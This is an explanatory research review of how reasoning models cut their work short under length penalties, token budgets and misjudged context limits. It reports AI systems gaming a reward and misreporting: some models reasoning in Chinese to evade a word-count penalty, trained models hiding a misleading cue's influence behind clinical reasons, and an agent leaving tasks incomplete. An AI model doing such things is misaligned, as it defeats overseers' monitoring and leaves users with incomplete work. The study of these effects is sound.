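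Small slips could produce such errors even in a model that knows the method perfectly. Lawsen calculates that if each token is right with probability p, a list of T tokens is right with probability p^T, though he doubts that this formula suits models that can recognise their own limits. At 99.99% accuracy, a list of 10,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time. But a constant rate of slips does not fit Apple's results. A first error around move 45 implies that about 2% of moves go wrong, and at that rate a model would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its moves, even the early ones, must have become less reliable as the number of disks grew.

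Both sides also tested whether the models failed because they lacked the method. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. Apple's researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. These results are compatible, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may well be able to write the program but unable to carry out hundreds of its steps itself. The program is a good answer for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but it doesn't show whether the model could have written out the list of moves.

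Lawsen's most damaging point was about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats, but Apple had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. The revised paper keeps only the sizes below six pairs and notes that most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. Neither a token limit nor a preference for brevity plausibly explains failing to write a list that short.

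### Asking for a few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position that the previous moves had reached. If the prospect of a long list had caused the failures, this should have prevented them. Over ten runs for each puzzle size, Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks.

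The test is an imperfect substitute for the original because a model asked to start in the middle of the puzzle has to work out where it is in the solution, which it wouldn't have to do if it had written all the earlier moves itself. Still, Gemini wasn't asked for a long answer, so at least some of its failures were errors in solving the puzzle.

In its River Crossing results, the number of moves was a poor guide to whether Gemini would finish, which also makes a general tendency to avoid long lists less likely. With a four-seat boat, which makes every size solvable, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. That takes up to 200 crossings, not far below the 255 moves for eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, which have shorter solutions but far less freedom in choosing them.

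The drop in reasoning length also reappeared. Once the Hanoi puzzles became too hard, Gemini used fewer tokens per request, even though each request was for only a few moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues read this as implicit recognition that the task was not feasible. A simpler possibility is that opening moves need less reasoning than later ones. Each run ended at the first mistake, so the average for the hardest puzzles comes mostly from opening moves.

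They also had two copies of Gemini work on the puzzle together, taking turns to propose moves. The pair did worse than a single copy and began to struggle at four disks. In most runs they made no illegal moves, but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the end. Their token use stayed high, so economising on text was not why those runs failed.

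## Reasoning shortened by length penalties and token budgets

The Tower of Hanoi experiments could not show why models reasoned less once the puzzles became too hard, because outsiders knew little about what the models' training had rewarded. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking an open model, training it with a reward for reasoning in fewer tokens, and comparing it with the original. Pressure to be brief can also arise by accident in training, or when an operator lowers the effort setting of a finished product, but in these experiments the researchers chose the pressure and know its exact strength.

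Developers usually use length penalties and token budgets to reduce cost. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, writes about 17,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Removing tokens that contribute nothing makes the model more efficient, but removing tokens that catch mistakes is a shortcut that a reader of the answer can't see.

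### Three ways to reward brevity

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used training methods. All three use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, so a program can check whether a response is correct. Without length pressure, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

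ThinkPrune, developed by Hou and colleagues, cuts each response off at L tokens during training and scores what is left:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens give the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

Shortening a response that already fits within the limit does not raise its score. With L at 4,000, a correct response of 3,900 tokens scores as well as one of 500.

L1, developed by Aggarwal and Welleck, puts a target length b in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and subtracts a penalty for every token by which the response misses it:

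reward = correctness − α × |b − length|

Here correctness is 1 or 0, and α is the reward lost for each token of difference from the target length. The target varies across training examples so that users can later choose a length. This version of L1 also penalizes responses shorter than the target.

The third method comes from the training of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and each response's length n is compared with the shortest and longest in that group:

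λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

A correct response receives a reward of 1 + βλ, where λ is the length term and β is its weight. An incorrect response receives βλ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the length term can penalize a long wrong answer but never rewards a short one.

Suppose a model writes three correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their length terms under the Kimi method are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Since all three are correct, length alone separates them. The three methods would reward them as follows, with illustrative settings:

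| Length of correct response | ThinkPrune, cut-off at 2,500 | L1, target 1,000, α = 0.0003 | Kimi, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Lowering β may make almost no difference to the effect of the Kimi penalty on easy problems. Many of these experiments use a training procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*). If three correct responses all earn 1, each ends up with 0, and the model learns nothing from them. Adding the length terms changes these values to about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so on problems the model already solves every time, it learns only from length. The values are the same whether β is 1 or 0.01, because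 β cancels out in the division.

The Kimi method also keeps favoring shorter correct responses, however short they already are. Three correct responses of 100, 101 and 102 tokens get the same length terms as the three in the table. On a problem the model can't solve, three wrong responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get length terms of 0, 0 and −0.5, so training discourages the longest attempt even though the shorter ones failed as well.

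### The price of a check

Suppose that under L1, with α at 0.0003, a model has reached its target length and has an answer. Checking it would take another 500 tokens and reduce the reward by 500 × 0.0003 = 0.15. The check therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points of accuracy from checking its answers, so training would discourage a 500-token check even if it caught every mistake. A user might well prefer to pay for those tokens. But if the response were still at least 500 tokens short of its target length, the check would earn a reward of 0.15 for its length alone, so a generous target encourages checking.

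The other methods penalize the same check differently. ThinkPrune applies no penalty if the answer still arrives before the cut-off, and gives no reward if it doesn't. The Kimi method lowers the reward by β × 500 / (n_max − n_min), provided that the check doesn't change which response is shortest or longest. That is a quarter of β if the lengths in the group span 2,000 tokens and half of β if they span 1,000. The penalty for a check therefore grows as the model's responses become more similar in length.

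None of these formulas distinguishes a useful check from a digression. The reward in *Correct, Concise and Complete* is meant to do so by penalising a correct response by the share of its tokens that come after the correct answer first appears. If that answer appears at token 2,000 and the model spends another 1,000 tokens confirming it, the penalty is a third. The reward does not penalise tokens spent correcting a wrong first answer.

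This makes checking worthwhile when the model is unsure. In the same example, suppose the check would catch any mistake and never spoil a right answer. If the first answer is right with probability p, the average loss from checking is p/3 and the average gain is 1 − p, so checking is worthwhile when p is below 75%. This rule is sensible for a model that knows how reliable its answer is, but an overconfident model would learn to skip checks it needs.

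### Fewer checks, and sometimes no reasoning

On one problem from the 2024 AIME, for example, the original Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer, 116, and then verified it seven times. After training with this reward, it verified the answer only two or three times (the paper gives both numbers). A second version, which was first trained on examples without a closing summary, did not verify the answer at all.

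All seven checks confirmed an answer that was already right, so dropping them did no harm here. But one example cannot show whether the model also drops checks that would have caught a mistake. On three sets of maths problems, the correct answer appeared fewer times in each chain of thought after training. The researchers call this count a coarse proxy for checking, since a model can repeat an answer without checking it.

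Accuracy on problems of different difficulty is more informative. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the much harder AIME:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.6% | 4,837 | 68.5% | 17,402 |
| Hard cut-off, lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 | 93.4% | 2,703 | 55.5% | 10,770 |
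| Kimi method | 92.2% | 1,734 | 50.2% | 7,475 |
| Penalty after first correct answer | 94.0% | 3,098 | 63.9% | 13,017 |

On MATH-500, every method removed at least a third of the tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. On the AIME, the Kimi method lowered accuracy by 18 points and the hard cut-off lowered it by 13. Even the penalty designed to spare useful checks lowered it by almost 5. Training with no length penalty other than a cap of about 16,000 tokens lowered it by only 1.5 points, so most of the loss came from the pressure to be brief. At least some of the reasoning removed on hard problems was therefore useful, but it is unclear from the figures whether that reasoning was checking or searching for a solution.

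A length reward can remove the reasoning altogether. Wang and colleagues use the term "length collapse" for cases where responses shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1-8B with a reward that added a cosine-shaped length term to the reward for correctness. Responses averaged 9 tokens, compared with 697 under the correctness reward alone, and accuracy over five sets of problems fell from 15.9% to 9.5%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the model still scored 25.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. When the model was trained with the Kimi method instead, responses averaged 97 tokens and accuracy was 13.3%.

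Llama's weakness at these problems may have made the Kimi method's effect worse. A model that fails most problems produces few correct answers for training to reinforce, but it can still avoid the penalty on long wrong answers by writing less.

In one example, the prompt asked the model to think step by step and find where x²/(x − 3)² is at least 0, but a model trained with the cosine reward wrote only the final answer. Wang and colleagues interpret this as rote memorisation, but the answer was correct and the problem is easy enough that a model might solve it without written steps. The response is still a shortcut, because the prompt asked for the steps.

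To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues trained another model to score how concise a solution is, and applied that score only to correct answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 39.3% with the plain correctness reward to 42.5%, while the average response fell from 745 to 597 tokens. Training can evidently reward brevity without destroying the reasoning. But the instructions used to produce the training scores list "additional confirmation or verification" as a fault, so the reward discourages checking directly, as well as through the length that checking adds.

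### Cutting the reasoning off

An operator can also shorten reasoning without retraining the model, but simply asking for less may not work. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a request for 256 tokens of reasoning produced 433, and models given a generous budget didn't use all of it. The length depended mainly on the problem rather than the requested budget. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed between about 89% and 92% whatever the budget.

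A hard token limit is more effective and more dangerous. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) first measured how many tokens four models used on AIME problems, then limited them to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. The experiment measures how much the missing reasoning contributed to the models' performance, although a response cut off by a limit is different from one in which the model takes a shortcut.

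When limited to 10% of their normal tokens, xAI's Grok 4.1 solved 83% of the problems, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved none. Grok may normally use far more reasoning than it needs, or it may have adapted better to the limit.

Su and colleagues also told the models to answer without any reasoning, and some did better that way than with truncated reasoning. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of the problems without reasoning and 17% with it. At the 10% limit, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% without reasoning and 17% with it. Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain of thought misleads the model, for example by leaving it with premises but no conclusion.

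A simpler explanation is that the model often reached the limit before stating an answer. The "no reasoning" replies may also have contained some reasoning. Su and colleagues only instructed the models not to reason, and set each limit as a percentage of the model's normal reply length in the same condition. AIME answers are whole numbers of at most three digits. If Gemini had normally replied with just the number, a limit of 10% would have left no room for it, yet Gemini solved two-thirds of the problems. Its normal replies were therefore probably longer than a bare answer.

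*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes a fairer test of partial reasoning. When a model reached its reasoning limit, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought, so the model could write its answer in the remaining space. They tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000, and the reasoning and answer shared a total of 32,000 tokens. For most models, accuracy on programming tasks rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off. Qwen3-8B and two other small models did better with a suitable limit than without one.

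This result is evidence against the idea that incomplete reasoning generally misleads a model. Without a reasoning limit, a model can use all 32,000 tokens before it writes any answer, and some of the improvement probably came from preventing this. The best limit varied between models, and for some combinations of model and task, more reasoning made the results worse.

Larger models can also score much lower under a tight token limit. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on four sets of maths problems. It averaged 54.4% with a budget of about 2,000 tokens and 88.0% with about 8,000. On AIME 2025, its score rose from 10% to 80%.

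Zeng and colleagues describe the smaller budget as a soft instruction to think for at most 2,048 tokens. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens on the AIME, which is close enough to the maximum that a hard cut-off may also have applied. If so, its low score is partly due to responses being cut off before they gave an answer, rather than to weaker reasoning.

### How much of the reasoning is redundant

Much of a model's reasoning can be cut without losing accuracy, at least on problems that are easy for the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-4B's average chain of thought on MATH-500 from 5,497 tokens to 1,061, while accuracy rose from 89% to 93%. The Kimi method shortened the average to 893 tokens, with 90% accuracy.

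Zeng and colleagues reproduce a chain of thought in which the model keeps reasoning after it has reached its answer. The problem defines a new operation on two fractions and asks for its value in one case. The model calculates 7 × 10 × 21/30 = 49, then recalculates it in several ways and gets 49 each time. It also rereads the definition, tries other fractions, and considers whether "simplified value" could mean something other than 49. A user paying for this reasoning would have good reason to want it shorter.

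But the same words can introduce a useful correction or a useless one. Zeng and colleagues examined every "Wait" in another chain of thought. The one at token 54 led the model to discover that it had misread the problem, while the one at token 1,273 led it to question a step it had already confirmed, which wasted about 700 tokens. The model had assigned a higher probability to the early "Wait" than to the late one, relative to the rest of the response.

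Zeng and colleagues used this difference to decide which tokens to discourage in long responses. One version of their method cut Qwen3-8B's token use by a factor of 4.2 on the four sets of maths problems and kept its accuracy about the same (62.7%, against 61.9% before). Another version cut token use by a factor of 2.7 and raised accuracy to 68.3%. They argue that the training removes redundant reasoning and keeps the rest.

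Zeng and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens, which makes their two trained versions compare more favorably with the original model. The original averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025, so it must often have reached the limit. It solved 33.3% of the problems, while the trained versions solved 30.0% and 33.3%. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, the original model solved 68.5% of that year's AIME problems with a limit of 40,000 tokens. How much the trained versions would gain from a larger limit is unknown.

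The comparison is still relevant to an operator who will pay for only 8,000 tokens, because at a fixed budget a short chain of thought that reaches an answer is more useful than the first part of a long one. Skipping the chain of thought could likewise match or beat full reasoning with the same number of tokens, since the saved tokens can be used to generate several direct answers and take a vote among them. Broken Chains offers some support for skipping, with the doubts already described. But in Zeng and colleagues' tests with the very small Qwen3-0.6B, a method that skipped reasoning and took a vote scored only 10.3%, while ordinary reasoning scored 40.7% using about five times as many tokens.

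A more promising approach is to teach a model where reasoning helps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares CARE, a method that does this, with ordinary GRPO training at limits from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. On competition maths, CARE mostly did as well as GRPO or better under tight limits, and its advantage tended to shrink as the limit grew. We would expect this if CARE mainly avoids unhelpful reasoning, which matters less when the limit is high.

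Redundant reasoning is also hard to remove cleanly after the fact. Zeng and colleagues deleted the apparently redundant parts of chains of thought and trained a model on what remained, but this approach failed. Useful self-corrections often looked as uncertain as useless detours, so they deleted both, and the remaining steps no longer followed from one another. When they pushed compression too far in reinforcement learning, accuracy collapsed and responses could get longer again, because the model began to repeat itself.

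### Whether shorter reasoning still explains the answer

People who oversee models read chains of thought to find out why a model gave an answer. A length penalty might remove the sentences they need, even if it leaves enough reasoning to solve the problem. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training each of three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, with ThinkPrune, the Kimi method and L1. They ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave 15 combinations of model and training setup to compare with the original models. All the training used maths problems, but the reasoning also became shorter on other subjects.

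They measured faithfulness, which is how well a chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answers. They also measured monitorability, which is how well an observer reading the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a misleading hint changed the answer.

#### Faithfulness

The faithfulness test asks whether the chain of thought helps someone predict the model's other answers. In one task, the model reads a patient's description and judges whether she has diabetes. Three other language models see the case and the answer, and predict what the model will say about a similar patient. They do this once without the chain of thought and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

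score = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the original Qwen3-8B, the predictors were right 68.3% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.8% with it. They gained 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, a score of about 30%.

Across seven tasks of this kind, the score was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by around 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to about 21%. The Kimi method shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and lowered its score from 32.7% to 23.0%. But when the Kimi method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without changing either model's score.

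The losses occurred mainly because the trained models became less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however accurate its explanation is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question to find the highest possible score. In 8 of the 11 combinations with losses, a fall in this ceiling explained more than half of the decline. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

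In the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo3-7B said yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it said yes for 91% of the patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The score for this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

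It is reasonable to call this a loss of faithfulness if the purpose is to predict what a model will do, but it would be misleading to infer from it that the shorter explanations left out the real reasons. Some evidence that they did comes from cases where a small change in the patient's description changed the model's answer. In those cases, the chain of thought became a worse guide in 10 of the 15 combinations, by 3 to 8 points, but it had already misled the predictors slightly before training.

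The total of 11 out of 15 also depends heavily on L1, which supplied nine of the combinations and eight of the losses. ThinkPrune and the Kimi method supplied the other six combinations, three of which were losses. L1 also harmed the models in other ways. With a target of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems fell from 92% to 68%. Olmo3-7B barely responded to its target, writing 1,231 tokens when asked for 512 and 1,422 when asked for 3,000.

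Shorter reasoning alone can't explain that damage. With the Kimi method, Olmo3-7B used 1,467 tokens per problem and its accuracy was 90%. With L1 and a target of 3,000 tokens, it used nearly the same number, but its accuracy was 67%. Some of L1's effect on consistency may therefore come from poor training.

#### Monitorability

To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue that could sway the model. In one test, the cue revealed the user's political views or other preferences, which could lead the model to give a sycophantic answer. In the other, the cue was a sentence added to a medical question, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong. A separate model then read only the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

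The score, taken from Guan and colleagues (2025), runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches with how well it avoids false alarms. Nobody can tell whether the cue caused any particular answer, so the calculation uses rates. If a model picks the wrong option 20% of the time without the cue and 50% with it, the cue accounts for at least 30 of those 50 points, or 60% of the answers that match it. A monitor that flags 45% of the matching answers is then counted as catching 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, of the influenced ones. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it also flags every uninfluenced answer.

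Monitorability fell much less than faithfulness. For sycophancy, no trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below that of the original model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still summarised the user's profile and related the answer to it. The trained models were also no more sycophantic than the originals.

For the medical cues, most losses were 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. The loss depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, rather than on its length in tokens. Olmo3-7B under this L1 setting wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

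After training, the model sometimes stopped mentioning the cue that influenced its answer. According to the monitor, Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. In one case, the cue named the wrong drug for a boy with muscle rigidity and a high fever after surgery. The original model chose that drug and cited the cue as its reason, while the trained model chose the same drug but gave clinical reasons.

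Other responses still mentioned the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion the model had reached independently, even though the cue had influenced the answer. Qwen3-4B wrote, for example, that "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Some trained models were also more easily swayed by the medical cues than the original models were, which makes undetected influence more serious.

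#### The prediction that length penalties hide reasoning

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized reasoning beyond a fixed length. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had found current models' chains of thought useful for monitoring, but also worried that compression could remove important reasoning.

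The newer results support the prediction only for heavy compression. One likely reason is that a model needs only one sentence to disclose an influence, such as the colleagues' opinion, whereas explaining a difficult diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A length penalty should do more harm when the revealing part of the reasoning is long, but neither of Lewis-Lim et al.'s monitoring tests covered such a case.

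MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, also found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. But some of their models got around the penalty, which was meant to shorten the reasoning, by reasoning in Chinese, which made it harder for many overseers to read. This presumably worked because Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word count would come out low. It is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

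Each of these tests involves a single question and its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also wanted to test agents on long tasks, where an unseen omission could do more damage, but even 32-billion-parameter models, several times larger than the ones they trained, could not complete the tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

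## Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushing near a limit it misjudged

The best-known case of an agent cutting long work short comes from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin in September 2025 to run on Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context window was nearly full, "even when it had plenty of room left". As the model approached the limit, it also summarised its progress and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task.

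Cognition first tried to prevent this with instructions. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so its engineers added another at the end. They also noticed that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

Changing the limit worked better. Sonnet 4.5 normally had a context window of 200,000 tokens, but Anthropic was also testing a window of a million. Cognition switched on the larger window and capped Devin's use of it at 200,000. Cognition reported that the model then behaved normally.

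### Why the larger window helped

The remedy is informative because Sonnet 4.5 gets its limit from Anthropic's servers. According to the company's *Understanding the context window*, the servers send the model the size of its window at the start of a conversation and the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call. If Devin has used 180,000 tokens, the count of remaining tokens is 20,000 with the standard window and 820,000 with the larger one.

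Cognition kept Devin's real limit at 200,000 tokens in both cases, so that limit can't explain the difference. The decline in accuracy that long conversations cause can't explain it either, because the conversations were equally long with the larger window. The remaining explanation is the model's estimate of its limit. Switching on a test feature might have changed something else on Anthropic's servers, but it would be quite a coincidence if that had stopped this particular behaviour.

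The wrong estimates are puzzling because the running count gives the model exact figures, so it shouldn't need to guess. An outdated count would make Sonnet 4.5 overestimate the room left, since the model keeps writing after each update, but it underestimated it. Cognition doesn't mention the count or quote any of the estimates, so it is unclear what the model based them on.

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been wrapping up for a deadline that didn't exist, rather than trying to save effort. It wrote more notes and summaries as it neared the end of its context window, and Cognition sometimes saw it use more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. A model trying to write less would presumably have dropped the notes first.

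Cognition's post is one company's account. It gives no rates and no controlled comparison of the two window sizes, and Cognition was changing other parts of Devin at the same time. However, Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour in their own harness for long coding tasks. In a post on harness design, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early was so strong that compaction (summarising the earlier conversation) did not solve the problem. The engineers had to clear the window entirely and start a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one, which added cost and delay.

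Compaction frees up room, so it is a little surprising that it wasn't enough. Anthropic says this is because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The summaries may have carried over remarks about running out of space, or the model may often have wrapped up before compaction began. The post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

### The label "context anxiety"

Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", and others adopted the name. The term describes only the model's tendency to wrap up early. The evidence is what the model wrote and what it left undone, which doesn't show that it felt anything.

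Researchers have since applied the name to other behaviour. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, used it for reasoning in which a model claims that a task is too long for it. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles each, with up to 12 disks, and had a panel of language models look for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". They then calculated how many of each model's failures involved giving up for this reason:

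| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that inspired the name, has one of the lowest shares. Sonnet 3.7 has the highest, although it predates the running count, so a model can evidently give up over a supposed limit without seeing such a count. But a single puzzle is very different from hours of coding, and these figures don't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 rushed in Devin.

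Igbinedion and colleagues compared responses from the same model to puzzles of the same size and found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a statement. Correct answers with these statements were also 54% longer than those without them, which is hard to reconcile with the model saving effort.

The researchers argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. The models' estimates were on average 24% too high after responses that mentioned a limit and 19% too low after the others. But the models gave these estimates after they had finished, so the misjudgment may not have come first. A model might also mention a limit because its response is already going badly, rather than the other way around.

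A training experiment helps show how much ability the complaints were hiding. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on correct reasoning that contained no complaints. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number. With seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two puzzles out of thirty, up from one. With five disks, it solved 25, up from 23. The model rarely solved the hardest puzzles even when it kept going, so the doubts it expressed were often justified.

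### Whether later models still do it

Anthropic's post on harness design says that its next large model, Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the rushing. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was gone and the restarts had become "dead weight". Neither post gives figures.

Anthropic has also stopped sending the running count to most of its newest models. Its current guide to context windows lists Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 as the models that receive it. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5 do not, though Fable 5 can still trim its work when a harness shows it a countdown.

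A model given a token budget can cut its work by more than the budget requires. In a training course for its partners, Anthropic gives the example of a research task that falls from 44,000 tokens to 11,000 when the developer sets a budget of 25,000. This is a good result if the shorter research is just as thorough, but the example includes no measure of quality.

The newest evidence comes from *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026). The NVIDIA researchers gave four models a tool for replacing parts of their history with summaries to free space in their context. The harness warned each model when its context was almost full. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to its first warning by giving its final answer, while the other three mostly freed space and continued.

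The limit on each request was real, but Opus had a way to continue and seldom used it. At small budgets, it scored lower than when the harness summarised the history automatically. So some of its answers were probably premature, although Devoto and colleagues don't report the quality of the answers it gave after a warning.

Another version of the test showed that Opus could use the tool. The researchers had told the models to consider summarising only once they had used 85% of the budget. Without this instruction, Opus summarised regularly, and with a budget of 128,000 tokens it typically started after using only about 20,000. Small changes in the instructions can therefore greatly affect how a model manages its remaining tokens.

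Devoto and colleagues call this early summarising "context anxiety", though an agent that summarises early can still finish the job. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also summarised much earlier without the instruction. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, they then scored about 8 points lower than when the harness managed their history. The gap is only about seven of the test's 90 questions, so it may be partly due to chance. The researchers suspect that Kimi learned to keep its context short because its training penalised long attempts, but they did not test this.

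### Agents that underestimate the work ahead

An agent can also misjudge a budget in the other direction and use too much. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models could predict the resources they still needed to finish a task. They recorded each model working without a budget limit, then replayed the run up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible.

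The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, information searches, repairs to real software and managing a simulated warehouse. On successful software repairs, GPT-5.2 Instant's range contained the true remaining cost 44% of the time, the best result. The figure was 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. Every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it, on every kind of task.

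Underestimating the remaining room, as Sonnet 4.5 did, leads an agent to stop too early. These models instead underestimated the remaining work, which leads an agent to carry on too long. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

Being good at a task did little to help a model predict the resources it would use. On the search task, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its predicted range contained the actual amount only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet. Training improved some kinds of prediction more than others. On the box-pushing puzzles, Lin and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 26% to about 90%, but after further training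 its ranges still contained the actual amount only 47% of the time.

Even imperfect predictions can be useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model judged it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. An agent that stops this way and reports its failure is not taking a shortcut.

The models made these predictions in replays, so the experiment doesn't show how they would act on a budget while working. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Agent in a Bottle*. They gave agents millions of items to process, such as product listings from which to extract a detail, and a budget of 5 million tokens. That is one or two tokens per item, so the agents had to build something that used fewer of their tokens, such as a program or a small model. The agents could check their remaining budget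 at any time, and were warned in their instructions that the harness would end the run when it reached zero.

Of 60 runs by ten models, 21 used up the budget, and eight of those ended without the required answer file. Four of the eight were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, a summary of its reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget", but GPT-5.6 Sol then started a script that labelled thousands of examples by repeatedly calling the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

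The researchers repeated all 21 runs with the budget still stated but the cut-off disabled, and some scores rose a great deal. On a task that involved detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.50, which is also the score for delivering nothing, to 0.80. But on judging whether products matched a search, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only about half as high as it did when it judged each item separately.

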